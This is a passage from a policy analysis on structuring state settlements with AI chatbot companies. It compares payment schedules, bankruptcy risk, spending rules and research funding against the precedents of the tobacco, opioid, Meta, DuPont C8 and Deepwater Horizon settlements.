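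By the end of that week, none of the three companies had said whether it would join (Swift, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal*). In late September, TikTok settled with Alabama, which had sued it in 2025. TikTok pays the state $116.2 million first, and another $183.8 million if 40 other attorneys general settle with it within a set time (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*).

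TikTok has copied Meta's method but reversed it, so that a state now gains when other states settle with the company. TikTok is also paying more per resident. Alabama gets about $22 per resident at first and about $58 if the others sign, while $5.3 billion divided among the residents of the places in Meta's agreement would be less than $20 each. TikTok is probably paying extra to get a first signature that it can show the other states.

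Alabama's agreement with TikTok has done little to bring Meta's $5 billion closer. In mid-November, Keller judged TikTok's promises weaker than Meta's even where the wording is similar, so they may not count as equivalent. Alabama also signed the Meta agreement, and if TikTok's terms are easier for comparable claims, Meta could ask Alabama to relax Meta's terms.

A clause like this would be even harder to satisfy in AI. A state could name the largest chatbot makers, but new ones with millions of users appear every year, and under Meta's rule each newcomer could prevent the money from being paid. An AI settlement could release part of the money for each rival that signs, in proportion to its number of users, so that one holdout or new app could not block the whole payment.

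### Three schedules for the example company

Suppose the states and the example company agree on ten years of payments. The company could pay a fixed $500 million a year or 1 percent of its revenue, which is now $40 billion. The totals depend on how the company grows:

| | Revenue stays flat | Revenue grows 30% a year | Revenue shrinks 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$500 million a year** | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion, if the company survives |
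| **1% of revenue** | $4 billion | $17 billion | $1.8 billion |
| **Whichever is larger each year** | $5 billion | $17 billion | $5 billion, if the company survives |

The fixed sum is larger than 1 percent of revenue if revenue never grows, but less than a third as large if revenue grows fast. The harm may grow as well. The fraud and the public costs of the crises now come to $1.2 billion a year, or 3 percent of revenue. If damage and revenue both grow by 30 percent a year, the ten-year damage is about $51 billion. The fixed sum then covers a tenth of it, while 1 percent of revenue covers a third, as it would at any growth rate that damage and revenue share. The states would need 3 percent of revenue to cover all of it.

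Revenue is an imperfect stand-in for harm. A company could double its revenue by selling software to banks while its consumer chatbot stayed the same size. Basing the payment only on consumer revenue would fix that, but the company could understate that revenue, since it decides how much of a bundled subscription counts as the chatbot. Cigarettes are easier to count because the federal government taxes each one.

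A percentage also gives the states a stake in the company's success, which was a problem with the tobacco settlement. An attorney general whose budget receives 1 percent of a chatbot maker's revenue may hesitate to ask a court to shut down its most popular feature. Taking whichever sum is larger reduces this problem, because the state still gets $500 million if the feature is shut down and revenue falls.

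None of these schedules rewards the company for making its product safer. The national tobacco plan that failed in 1998 would have imposed yearly surcharges on the industry if teenage smoking did not fall by set amounts. The same idea could work for AI once someone can count crises or scams reliably from one year to the next. Until then, a payment that depended on the count would encourage the company to detect fewer of them.

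### Free products and rivals nobody can charge

The tobacco payments raised the price of every pack. Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, so companies have no price to raise for them. Suppose 95 million of the example company's 100 million users are on the free version, and the company owes $12 a year for each user, which adds up to the $1.2 billion. If it recovered the money from its 5 million subscribers alone, each would pay another $240 a year, doubling the price of a typical $20 monthly subscription. The company would more likely show more advertisements or limit the free version.

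The tobacco settlements were partly meant to reduce smoking, but chatbots help most of their users. Anyone whose free version is cut back can also switch to another chatbot within a minute. Charging AI companies per user therefore risks sending the users least able to pay to a company that hasn't signed a settlement and spends the least on safety. This is a reason to charge a fixed sum or a share of revenue instead, since each extra free user would then add little to what the company owes.

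Some rivals cannot be charged. Several developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A scammer running one on a private computer has no account, pays no one and leaves no record with the developer. The developer may also be a foreign company with no assets in the United States. The tobacco states could make companies outside the settlement pay into escrow because cigarettes pass through licensed distributors. A similar law for AI could cover companies that host open models for paying customers, since they have accounts and bills, but not copies people run on their own computers.

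A settlement that raised the example company's costs much more than its rivals' might therefore shift fraud from a company that can detect it to software that nobody monitors. The size of that shift depends on how good the free substitutes are, and they are probably good enough to write a convincing scam message, which does not take the best model available. This weakens the case for reducing fraud by raising prices, but not the case for making the company pay for harm it could have prevented.

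### Paying in shares

A company short of cash could pay in shares, as Clearview did. If investors valued the example company at 20 times its revenue, or $800 billion, a 1 percent stake would be worth $8 billion. The states would benefit if the company grew.

For a state that has to police the company, though, shares are worse than a percentage of revenue. A strict injunction would lower the value of the state's own shares, which could discourage the attorney general from seeking one. Shares also lose value when a company's products turn out to be dangerous, so the states' compensation would be worth least when the harm was worst. In a bankruptcy, shareholders are paid after everyone else, including people with injury claims.

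Selling the shares at once, or giving them to an independent fund that cannot vote them and must sell them by a deadline, would remove most of the conflict. But a state that plans to sell immediately gains little by taking shares, unless the company has no other way to pay.

### If the company cannot pay

Character.AI, the companion chatbot company in the *Garcia* case, shows how little money can be left for claimants. Once valued at more than $1 billion, it announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of a little over $32 million. If the court approves the sale, that would cover 16 claims of $2 million each, but bankruptcy lawyers and any secured lenders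 get paid first.

Character.ai's chatbot service will keep running under its new owner, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Buyers in bankruptcy auctions usually take a business free of its old debts, so the chatbot can keep operating while the people it allegedly hurt share the proceeds. The sale includes user data, and 42 state attorneys general had objected to selling users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). The company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18.

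Much of Character.AI's value had left the company long before the filing. In 2024 Google hired its founders and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence to its technology, in a deal that bought out the early investors. A ten-year settlement starting in 2023 would have depended on a company that had lost its leading researchers by the second year. The MSA addresses a similar risk by requiring a cigarette maker that sells a brand to make sure the buyer takes on the payments that go with it. An AI settlement could apply the same rule to a company's models, user accounts and key staff, and make all remaining instalments due at once if the company transfers them without the states' consent.

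Other protections are harder on the defendant. A wealthy investor or parent company could guarantee the payments, or the states could take a legal claim on particular assets, which would put them ahead of ordinary creditors. Setting payments as a share of revenue protects both sides a little, because the payments fall when business is bad, whereas a fixed debt of $500 million a year could help bankrupt a company whose income was collapsing.

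The simplest protection is to take the money early. Ten yearly payments of $500 million have a present value of about $3.9 billion at 5 percent if each comes at the end of its year. A company with $40 billion in revenue could probably borrow that much and pay the states immediately. If the company then failed, the loss would fall on its lenders, who are better at judging that risk than an attorney general's office.

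## Making the money reach the harm

States can spend settlement money on anything unless something restricts them, and the negotiators of the MSA imposed no restriction. Legislatures have since used tobacco payments for school buildings, tax relief and budget gaps, and many sold decades of future payments for cash. With this record in mind, lawyers for the states and counties wrote spending rules into the opioid settlements. The Meta agreement lacks most of those rules.

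### Where the tobacco money went

In fiscal year 2026 the states budgeted $728.6 million for preventing tobacco use and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. That is 3.4 percent of the $21.7 billion they expected to collect from settlement payments and tobacco taxes. Settlement payments alone are probably $6 billion or $7 billion a year, and the $728.6 million equals 10 to 12 percent of that. It is also 22 percent of the $3.3 billion a year that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. Only Maine meets its recommended level, and 17 states spend less than a tenth of theirs.

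The campaign lobbies for more prevention money, so an official count is a useful check. In 2007 GAO totalled how the 46 MSA states had used their settlement money between 2000 and 2005. Tobacco control received 3.5 percent, health programmes (including Medicaid) about 30 percent, and budget shortfalls about 23 percent. The campaign is right that little goes to prevention, but its percentage leaves out a good deal of spending on people who were already ill.

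Some of the rest had little to do with health. Kentucky received $94.4 million this year (LexingtonKY.news, *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*). It gives half of its payments to agriculture, mainly to help tobacco farmers move to other products. Dennis Scanlon, a health policy researcher at Penn State, recalled published stories of tobacco money paying for "sprinkler heads for golf courses" (Hall, 2026, *Meta settlement brings questions about where and how to use the money*).

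The states can reply that the money was theirs, because they had paid smokers' medical bills from their general budgets, at the expense of roads, schools and taxpayers. Repaying those budgets compensates the party that bore the loss. Even the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids describes the payments as "compensation for tobacco-related health care costs".

This is a better defence of the early payments than of the later ones, because part of each payment now covers illness that better prevention would have avoided. The federal government had paid more than half of Medicaid bills and was normally entitled by law to a share of the recovery, but in 1999 Congress let the states keep all the money. The Senate rejected a proposal to make them spend 20 percent on reducing smoking and 30 percent on other health programmes.

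How well the same defence would work for AI depends on the legal claim. A state that recovers its own spending on emergency care can reasonably return the money to its general budget, but a state that wins a public nuisance case cannot, because the court awards that money to end the harm. Most of the states suing OpenAI are seeking civil penalties, which punish the company without compensating anyone, so state law or the settlement has to specify where the money goes.

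### Selling future payments

States that wanted their tobacco money sooner sold the right to it. The legislature would create a public corporation solely to buy some or all of the state's future payments, using cash raised by selling bonds to investors. Each April, when the tobacco companies paid, the corporation used the money to repay the bondholders and returned anything left over to the state. In most of these deals the state did not guarantee the bonds, so if people smoked less than forecast, the investors took the loss.

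Rhode Island sold $685 million of these bonds in 2002 and used the money largely to retire older debt and balance its budget. In 2007 it raised another $197 million with capital appreciation bonds, which pay no interest until they mature, so the unpaid interest earns interest too. By 2052, when the last bonds fall due, the debt will have grown to about $2.8 billion. The interest rate is ordinary, but at 6 percent a year an unpaid debt grows roughly fourteenfold in 45 years. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, calculated in 2014 that a handful of states had raised about $3 billion with such bonds and promised to repay $64 billion.

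These ratios exaggerate the cost. A dollar in 2052 is worth far less than a dollar now, and the bondholders may never collect the full amount, because cigarette sales are falling faster than the forecasts assumed. Rhode Island can lose only the payments it pledged, but it can lose nearly all of them, since the corporation has to repay the bonds before it returns anything. The legislature spent the cash within a few years, and residents who fall ill from smoking in the 2040s will get no benefit from it.

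The payments from an AI settlement would be just as easy to sell. Suppose a state is due a tenth of the example company's $500 million a year, or $50 million a year for ten years. Investors who want an 8 percent return, to cover the risk that the company fails, would pay about $336 million for those payments. The sale would protect the state against the company's bankruptcy, but a legislature with a deficit could then spend all the money in one year. The same could happen if the company paid everything up front. A settlement could permit either arrangement if the cash goes into a trust that releases it over the same ten years.

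### The opioid rules

The 2021 and 2022 opioid agreements require at least 85 percent of the money to go to abatement, which they call "opioid remediation". The term covers programmes that address opioid misuse, treat addiction or reduce the epidemic's other effects, and it also covers repaying governments for past programmes of this kind. At least 70 percent of the money must pay for future remediation, which limits these repayments. (This minimum is separate from the 70 percent share that goes to a common fund in states without their own formula.) Out of every $100, at least $70 goes to future programmes, up to $15 can repay governments for past ones, and up to $15 can pay for anything, including lawyers and administration.

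An annex lists approved uses in two parts. The first contains core strategies, such as naloxone (which reverses overdoses), medication for addiction, care for pregnant women and their babies, and treatment in jails. The second is much longer and covers treatment, prevention and other strategies, such as research and help for first responders. A government can also pay for something on neither list if it fits the definition.

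The companies had a tax reason to accept these rules. Federal law lets a company deduct a payment to a government only if the agreement identifies it as restitution, remediation or the cost of complying with the law. A company therefore has a financial interest in how the agreement labels the money, but not in what a county buys with it five years later.

Yet the national agreements leave enforcement to those same companies, as KFF Health News' *Who’s Policing Opioid Settlement Spending?* points out, and legal experts doubt that the companies are watching. Few states have filled the gap. Louisiana Legislative Auditor's *Opioid Settlement Funds* (2025) found that nobody in Louisiana had the job of enforcing the agreements. The state's opioid taskforce can only advise, and the same is true of the oversight bodies in 25 states. (That count relies on fact sheets that the Opioid Settlement Tracker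 published in 2023, which the auditor did not verify.)

New Mexico has one of the stronger systems. Each local government must keep its opioid money in a separate fund, which auditors examine every year with the rest of its accounts. If they find an improper purchase, the local government must move the same amount from its other revenue into opioid programmes, and it receives no further payments until the State Auditor confirms the transfer. The auditor can therefore recover money without filing a lawsuit. However, the system depends on the quality of the audits. The New Mexico Office of the State Auditor's *Opioid Settlement Expenditures by New Mexico Local Governments* (2026) reports that six counties were late with their latest accounts and that one had mixed its opioid money with money from other sources, so nobody could tell what the opioid money had bought.

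### What governments did with the opioid money

Recent audits mostly describe money that governments have not yet spent. CBS News' *Michigan cities and counties have spent 18% of opioid settlement funds* reports that Michigan's counties, cities and townships had received $214 million by mid-December 2025 and spent $38 million (18 percent). Of the 258 that reported, 75 (29 percent) had spent nothing. The figures come from the state, which did not track what local governments bought during the first two and a half years of payments. The state has these figures only because the attorney general renegotiated the spending agreement in July 2025 with the 86 local governments that had sued. The new terms, described in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Releases Opioid Settlement Spending Guidance and Report* (2026), require a report every year.

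Other states show the same pattern. In New Mexico, 15 of 33 counties and seven of the 12 municipalities with their own allocations had reported no spending by the end of fiscal year 2025. Louisiana had distributed $98.5 million to its parishes (the state's counties) and sheriffs by October 2024, and those who answered the auditor's survey had spent $8.6 million. Only 56 percent answered, so total spending was higher, but it would have to be several times higher for most of the money to have been spent.

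**Police spending** draws the most criticism. Louisiana gives a fifth of its local opioid money to sheriffs. The 24 sheriffs who reported spending used $2.7 million of their $4 million on first responders, a category that included law enforcement staff. They spent $5,841 on treating opioid addiction and about $410,000 on people in the criminal justice system. Hall cites an investigation by KFF Health News and Johns Hopkins University, which found that $61 million of opioid money went to law enforcement in 2024, some of it for cameras that read licence plates. That is about 2 percent of a year's payments if the settlements bring in an average of roughly $3 billion a year. Many of these purchases are arguable rather than plainly forbidden, because the approved uses include some help for first responders.

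**Replacing existing budgets** is harder to see and potentially much larger. Suppose a county already spends $1 million a year on addiction treatment. It receives $1 million in opioid money, spends that on treatment, and moves its own $1 million to road repairs. The county has spent all the settlement money on remediation, but patients are no better off. The national agreements do not forbid this, although some states do. In mid-2025 New Jersey's legislature gave $45 million of opioid money to hospital systems to soften federal cuts to Medicaid, over the objections of the state's attorney general. In 2024 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued to stop the legislature from giving $115 million in opioid money to the prisons department, and lost.

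People who notice misuse of opioid settlement money often have nowhere to report it. Toni Torsch, a Maryland woman whose son died of an overdose, complained to the attorney general that a county had bought guns with the money, and the office told her this was not its responsibility. In 2025 the Opioid Policy Institute and Popular Democracy, two advocacy groups, asked 56 state and territorial attorneys general how to report misuse, and found that only three states described a process. South Carolina and New Jersey pointed people to a general complaint form, and Oklahoma created a special form after the groups asked.

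The two groups also started a public database of about 150 suspected misuses, from $2,362 for a Missouri county's roads department to $375,600 for a body scanner in a Michigan jail. These are allegations, and the institute's director decides which ones to publish. State audits do not confirm or refute them. Louisiana's auditor stated that it did not examine whether purchases were proper, and the one complaint that Oklahoma had received by late June 2025 had no merit. Because the database lists purchases, it also misses unspent money. Michigan's localities had not spent $176 million, enough to buy more than 450 of those scanners.

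### The case for spending slowly

Counties may leave opioid settlement money unspent because they are still planning, not because they are neglecting the problem. The payments run for up to 18 years, and a clinic opened with the early ones will need other funding when they end. Michigan's association of counties advised its members to plan for this before spending. Some of the counties that had spent nothing by December 2025 have since finished their plans.

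A local government may also have no suitable organisation to fund. Only eight of the 38 New Mexico local governments that answered the auditor's survey said they had enough treatment providers, and 20 reported gaps. Doña Ana County offered money for maternal and child health and received no applications, so it started helping local organisations become eligible. A county that rushed might instead have given the money to whichever agency was available, which in many places is the sheriff's office.

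Waiting also does harm, because money that arrives after the worst of an epidemic saves fewer lives. Michigan's drug deaths fell from 3,096 in 2021 to about 1,700 in 2025, while most of the local money sat in bank accounts. Some of the earlier deaths were preventable. The two motives for waiting are easier to tell apart when a government has a written plan with dates and amounts. In New Mexico, 16 of the 38 had one. In Louisiana, 11 of 29 parishes and 11 of 43 sheriffs did.

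The places that have moved faster tend to be large or to work together. Seven small New Mexico counties pooled their money in 2022 to build a treatment programme, and two more counties and a village have since joined. Albuquerque and the county around it buy services jointly and publish their spending on a shared website. Indiana set aside $25 million to match what local governments put into their own projects, so that a county had to commit money too. The largest project, at about $2.7 million, provides treatment and housing for women, some with children. North Carolina requires a county to pass a resolution naming the programme and the amount before spending anything, which creates a public record at little cost.

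None of these examples has good evidence on results. New Mexico's auditor says its cases cannot show effectiveness, and most of the programmes are too new to have affected death rates. The examples do show that a government can spend the money on treatment and account for it at the same time.

### Any lawful purpose

The Meta agreement has much looser terms. Pennsylvania's attorney general can use the state's share for "any lawful purpose". The agreement lists non-binding examples related to young people's mental health, including the 988 crisis line, after-school and summer programmes, public education, digital literacy counsellors, training for medical staff, and grants to schools and local governments. Each state has its own payment terms, and some are stricter, but Hughes (2026), in *Meta settlement to fund states' consumer protection efforts*, reports that most of the money will go to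 the states' consumer protection funds. Such funds typically pay for an attorney general's own investigations and lawsuits.

Since August, states have begun to argue over who decides how to spend the Meta settlement money. Minnesota expects between $214 million and $307 million. Unless its legislature acts, the money will go into the general fund, where lawmakers can use it for anything (Van Oot, 2026, *How Minnesota could spend its $200 million Meta settlement*). Officials in Wyoming expect the same for their share, WyoFile reported. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, has proposed that his office keep one third of the state's money (Scott, 2026, *Attorney General seeks larger share of money from Meta deal*). In Illinois, a teachers' union issued its demands for the state's entire $768 million within hours of the settlement (Miller, 2026, *Groups eye Meta settlement money*). Pennsylvania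 expects $516 million to $729 million, and The Express predicts a political contest over it (2026, *Pa. is getting at least $516M from a Meta settlement*).

Letting attorneys general keep part of the money can help them cover the high cost of suing a company as large as Meta or OpenAI and make them less dependent on private lawyers who take a percentage. But an attorney general whose office keeps a third of every payment has a reason to prefer cash to changes in the product, and the public cannot easily see whether that preference affected a deal. A fixed enforcement budget would provide the resources without that incentive.

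Mississippi's share is at least $189 million. The attorney general, Lynn Fitch, who is running for governor, was due to set the spending terms in a court filing, and has said that the money will pay for awareness, outreach and programmes for children. Goldberg and Siegler (2026), in *AG Lynn Fitch could have ‘virtually unlimited latitude’*, point out that she may not have the final say. After the tobacco settlement, a board created by the attorney general's office spent part of the state's money on preventing smoking, and was one of the few bodies in the country to use tobacco money for its intended purpose. In 2007 the state's Supreme Court ended the board's funding, which rested on a court order, because only the legislature could appropriate the money.

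Washington state has already chosen to put settlement money into its budget. KIRO 7's *Wash. Attorney General plans to transfer $30 million from Meta settlement* (2026) reported that the attorney general, Nick Brown, plans to transfer the money to the legislature in January 2027, when it faces a projected shortfall of $4 billion. He hopes lawmakers will use it to save youth programmes from cuts, and warned them not to start new programmes that need permanent funding. The state expects at least $239 million over ten years, so the first transfer is more than an average year's payment.

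Under the usual test, this counts as replacing an existing budget. It may still help children if the legislature would otherwise have cut the programmes, but nobody can know what lawmakers would have done. A rule against replacement therefore needs a fixed baseline, such as average spending over the three years before the settlement. A state in a real crisis would then have to breach the rule openly or ask a judge to relax it.

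Two states are considering better arrangements. A Kentucky bill would put the state's $358 million, and money from later social media settlements, into a trust fund. A state commission would give grants to communities, which would have to show results. The bill passed the House in 2026 but not the Senate, and its sponsor told the Kentucky Lantern that she will bring it back in 2027. Minnesota is looking at whether it can pay restitution to individual users, as Iowa has decided to do. Restitution would be very different from the opioid settlements, but it brings back the problem of low claims rates.

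### A spending checklist

The failures in these cases suggest six conditions for an AI settlement.

| Condition | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| **A binding purpose**, with a list of approved uses | Tobacco payments filled budget gaps, and Meta's can too |
| **A separate trust** that pays out over a fixed period | Rhode Island sold decades of payments; a New Mexico county mixed its opioid money with other funds |
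| **A ban on replacing existing budgets**, measured against a fixed baseline | Arizona's legislature gave $115 million of opioid money to the prisons department |
| **Public reports** that list each purchase | Michigan did not track local purchases for two and a half years |
| **An enforcer** with the power to recover money | The companies that paid have no reason to check, and some attorneys general say it is not their job |
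| **Seats for people who were harmed** on the body that chooses programmes | Mississippi gave the people worst hit by opioids little chance to say how they wanted the money used |

Public reports are the cheapest item, and people with different politics support them. Sill (2026) argues for them in *States must publicly track and show how they spend Meta's settlement money*, written for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. The opioid agreements require governments to report money they spend on purposes other than opioid remediation, but officials who misuse money seldom describe it that way. A list of every purchase lets journalists and families judge the spending for themselves.

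Oversight can be inexpensive. Louisiana's taskforce can keep up to 3 percent of the money for administration, and by December 2024 it had spent only about an eighth of what it had set aside. It may have spent too little, since half of the sheriffs who answered the survey said they did not know the approved uses.

Former patients and bereaved families can tell a committee which services failed them. Organisations that want grants also seek seats, so members should not vote on money for their own employers. For AI harm, the committee should include people who lost money to scams, because they have no organised lobby and a mental-health charity would not think to invite them.

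The hardest part is making any of this bind a legislature. An attorney general can promise a company that the state will spend the settlement money on crisis care, and a court can write the promise into its judgment, but in many states only the legislature can appropriate public money. Every state passed the MSA's escrow law to protect its payments, so an AI settlement could similarly hold back a state's payments until its legislature had created the trust and adopted the spending rules. Any forfeited money would have to go to the states that complied, because if it went back to the company, the company would profit from every legislature that refused.

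### What reaches the harm from $500 million

The example company pays the states $500 million a year. If the states spend about 3 percent of it on the harm, as they do with tobacco revenue, that is $15 million a year. Divided among the 10,000 people whose crises the chatbot causes each year, it comes to $1,500 each, compared with public costs of $20,000 each, and leaves nothing for fraud. If everyone obeyed a rule requiring 85 percent to be spent on the harm, $425 million would be available. That would cover the $200 million in public costs of the crises and leave $225 million for preventing fraud and repaying its victims.

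Several things could reduce the $425 million even if every state obeyed the rule. If half of it replaced money the states were already spending, only about $213 million would be new. Legal fees could also take a share before the rule applied. In New Mexico, outside lawyers are due $249 million of the state's $920 million in opioid money, or 27 percent, partly because the state took some companies to court on its own. At that rate, the states would receive $365 million a year, 85 percent of which is $310 million. If the states then spent as slowly as Michigan's localities, about $55 million of each year's payment would have reached anyone by the end of the third year.

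The list of approved uses would also be harder to write than it was for opioids. Doctors already knew that naloxone and medication for addiction save lives, so the opioid money only had to pay for more of both. No treatment has a comparable record for people in a crisis that a chatbot caused or made worse. A sensible list might begin with crisis lines and emergency psychiatric care, which help whatever the cause, and with training doctors to ask patients about their chatbot use. For fraud, it could include repaying documented losses and paying banks to delay suspicious transfers. The states should expect to drop some of these uses after a few years, so the list needs a review date.

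That uncertainty is a good reason to spend slowly at first, but legislators could also use it to justify leaving the money unspent or taking it for something else. A five-year deadline would help. Any money the trust had not committed by then could go to the fund for individual victims, since even the full $500 million a year would not repay all the fraud.

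## Paying for research from a settlement

The example company's money could also pay for research, such as how to treat people in a crisis caused by a chatbot. Several American settlements have paid for research or public education, and a few changed later court cases or teenagers' behaviour. Those that worked gave the defendant no say in the research questions, and most of their troubles came from terms the defendant had negotiated.

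### The foundation in the tobacco settlement

Part of the tobacco money never passed through a state treasury, so no legislature could divert it. The MSA set up a charity, the American Legacy Foundation, which renamed itself Truth Initiative in 2015. The cigarette makers owed it $25 million a year for ten years, plus $1.45 billion between 1999 and 2003 for public education about smoking. The $1.7 billion total is less than 1 percent of the $206 billion that the states expected. The companies had no seat on the foundation's 11-member board. National associations of attorneys general, governors and state legislators each chose two directors, and those six chose five more with backgrounds in health or child psychology.

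The foundation's main project was "truth", an advertising campaign for teenagers, begun in 2000, about how cigarette companies had manipulated people like them. In one advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside the headquarters of Philip Morris. Florida had tried the approach in 1998 with money from its own settlement, and smoking among its middle-school pupils fell by about 40 percent in two years.

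The national campaign reached some television markets much more than others, which let researchers estimate its effect. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared the markets in a 2005 study in the *American Journal of Public Health*. Smoking among American pupils in grades 8, 10 and 12 fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18 percent in 2002, and they attributed about 22 percent of that fall to the campaign, which is 1.6 percentage points, or some 300,000 fewer young smokers. The true effect could be much smaller, because the advertisements were not assigned at random and cigarette prices and state programmes were changing in the same years. Even so, the campaign was probably worth the money. A 2009 analysis by David Holtgrave and colleagues estimated that it cost about $324 million and prevented $1.9 billion in medical spending, so even a third of that saving would be nearly twice the cost.

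Philip Morris ran its own campaign for teenagers in the same period, with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke." Farrelly's group found in 2002 that teenagers who had seen it were, if anything, more open to smoking.

A clause in the MSA ended most of the foundation's income. From 2004, the companies owed it $300 million a year only if the participating manufacturers had held at least 99.05 percent of the cigarette market the previous year. By then, companies outside the settlement had taken around 8 percent, so the payments stopped. The foundation had saved enough to keep running on its investments, but on a smaller scale.

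Another clause barred the foundation from "vilification" of any person or company. Lorillard invoked it over a radio advertisement in which a dog walker phoned the company and offered to sell it dog urine as a source of the urea found in cigarettes. The dispute lasted until 2006, when Delaware's supreme court ruled for the foundation. An AI company might well ask for a similar clause, and the states should refuse it, because a research body that spends years defending its tone in court will become cautious about its findings too.

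### Research in place of damages

In 1991 a group of non-smoking flight attendants sued the cigarette makers in Miami over illnesses they blamed on smoke in aircraft cabins. Their class had up to 60,000 members. The companies settled in October 1997, during the trial, and paid $300 million for a research foundation, the Flight Attendant Medical Research Institute, and $49 million for the lawyers. The flight attendants received nothing, although $300 million divided among 60,000 people would have come to $5,000 each.

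They kept the right to sue individually for compensation, and the companies took on the burden of disproving that second-hand smoke can cause certain diseases, including lung cancer. This helped much less than the lawyers had hoped. About 3,000 people sued, and nearly all of the few whose cases reached a jury lost, because they still had to show that cabin smoke had caused their own illness. Lynn French, one of those who sued, won $5.5 million in 2002, but the judge cut the award to $500,000.

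The institute has flight attendants on its board, and medical experts review its applications. It paid for research centres on second-hand smoke at universities including Johns Hopkins and the University of California, San Francisco, and for work on detecting lung cancer early. Some flight attendants thought this was a poor exchange. In 2010 lawyers for a group of them asked a court to examine the institute's spending and give the attendants the remaining money. The case became a dispute over the lawyers' conflicts of interest, and Florida's supreme court disqualified the lawyers in 2014.

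An AI settlement that paid only for research would draw the same complaint from people who had been hurt. The $300 million funded useful science, but the money came from settling the class members' claims, and most members had no say in the settlement.

### A panel whose findings bound both sides

The most useful precedent for AI is a pollution case. For decades DuPont released a chemical called C8, or PFOA, from a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and it reached the drinking water of some 70,000 people there and across the river in Ohio. Residents sued in 2001. Nobody then knew with confidence what C8 did to people, so neither side could predict the outcome of a trial.

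Under the settlement, which a court approved in 2005, three epidemiologists accepted by both sides had to decide whether each disease had a "probable link" to C8, meaning that exposure was more likely than not linked to that disease among class members. If the panel found no probable link, class members could not sue over that disease. If it found one, DuPont could no longer deny that C8 could cause the disease, but it could still argue that something else had caused a particular person's case. DuPont also paid for filters in the water systems.

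A probable link is much easier to establish than the doubling of risk that an individual plaintiff must show when relying on statistics alone. The panel could be sure of a link even if the chemical raised the rate of a disease by only a fifth.

DuPont paid the class $70 million for a health and education project. The class's lawyers used the money to collect evidence instead of dividing it among the residents. They offered each resident up to $400 to answer a questionnaire and give blood, and about 69,000 people took part. The panel combined their results with estimates of how much C8 each person had swallowed over the years, and studied more than 50 diseases. By October 2012 it had found probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy.

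About 3,500 people with those conditions then sued. Juries found for the plaintiffs in the first trials, and in 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the company it had spun off, settled the rest for about $671 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each. The research programme had no power to award compensation, but its findings made those claims worth settling.

However, the panel took about seven years, and some residents died before it finished. Over that period, a chatbot maker may replace its model a dozen times, and could fairly say that the finding applied to a product it no longer sold. A panel on chatbots would need to report within about two years and frame its questions around features that last from one model to the next, such as memory of earlier conversations or a tendency to agree with the user.

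### Research money from an oil spill

The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. It also led to two research programmes of $500 million each, which allows an unusually clean comparison.

The Gulf Research Program came from the criminal cases over the Deepwater Horizon spill. BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, pleaded guilty and agreed to give the National Academy of Sciences $350 million and $150 million respectively for work on offshore safety, human health and the environment in the Gulf. The Academy chooses the projects with the help of an advisory board, without the companies' involvement. The money has to last 30 years, so the programme has only about $17 million a year before investment income. It has paid for fellowships, research grants and expert reports. It started slowly,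 and its remit is so broad that it is hard to judge whether it has succeeded.

BP had voluntarily set up the other one, the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, weeks after the explosion. It spent $50 million a year for ten years. BP and an alliance of the Gulf states each appointed half of its board, outside scientists reviewed the applications, and researchers had to publish their data. It produced well over a thousand papers before it closed in 2020. BP's involvement does not seem to have corrupted the work, perhaps because the rules on publication were strict and BP could not have hidden the spill anyway. But no court had ordered the initiative, so it depended on BP's willingness to pay.

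In February 2025 the Justice Department again barred most settlements that send money to outside groups, which mostly closes the federal route for now. The policy has changed with each recent administration and does not apply to state attorneys general.

### The cigarette makers' own research

The worst precedent is the research body that cigarette makers set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. In January 1954, after the first widely reported studies linking smoking to lung cancer, the companies bought full-page notices in some 400 newspapers promising to support independent research. The council spent close to $300 million over four decades, about as much as the flight attendants' institute cost.

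Much of that research was sound. The council had a board of reputable scientists and funded more than 1,000 researchers, many of whom worked on the basic biology of cancer. Few of the grants paid for studies of whether cigarettes cause disease, which the companies kept calling an open question that needed more study. Industry lawyers also chose some "special projects" themselves, partly to develop friendly expert witnesses. The council closed under the MSA, and in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had used it in a scheme to deceive the public.

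So requiring grants to go to good scientists would not have been enough. A similar body for AI could fund excellent research on how language models store facts without ever counting how many users had a crisis. That would suit a company that wanted the question left unanswered, even if the scientists did nothing wrong.

### What judges allow in class actions

A class action settlement can fund research through a cy pres award. In 2010 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, recommended that courts allow this only when paying class members is impractical or when money remains after paying them. It also recommended that the recipient's work match the interests of the class as closely as possible.

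The federal appeals court that covers California has applied the second condition strictly. In 2011 it rejected a settlement with AOL, which had inserted advertisements into its customers' emails without permission. The settlement gave money to local charities in Los Angeles, and the court rejected it because the class was spread over the whole country and the charities had nothing to do with email. The next year the court rejected a settlement with Kellogg, which had exaggerated what its cereal did for children's attention. Kellogg had offered $5.5 million worth of food to charities that feed the poor, which is a good cause but unrelated to false advertising.

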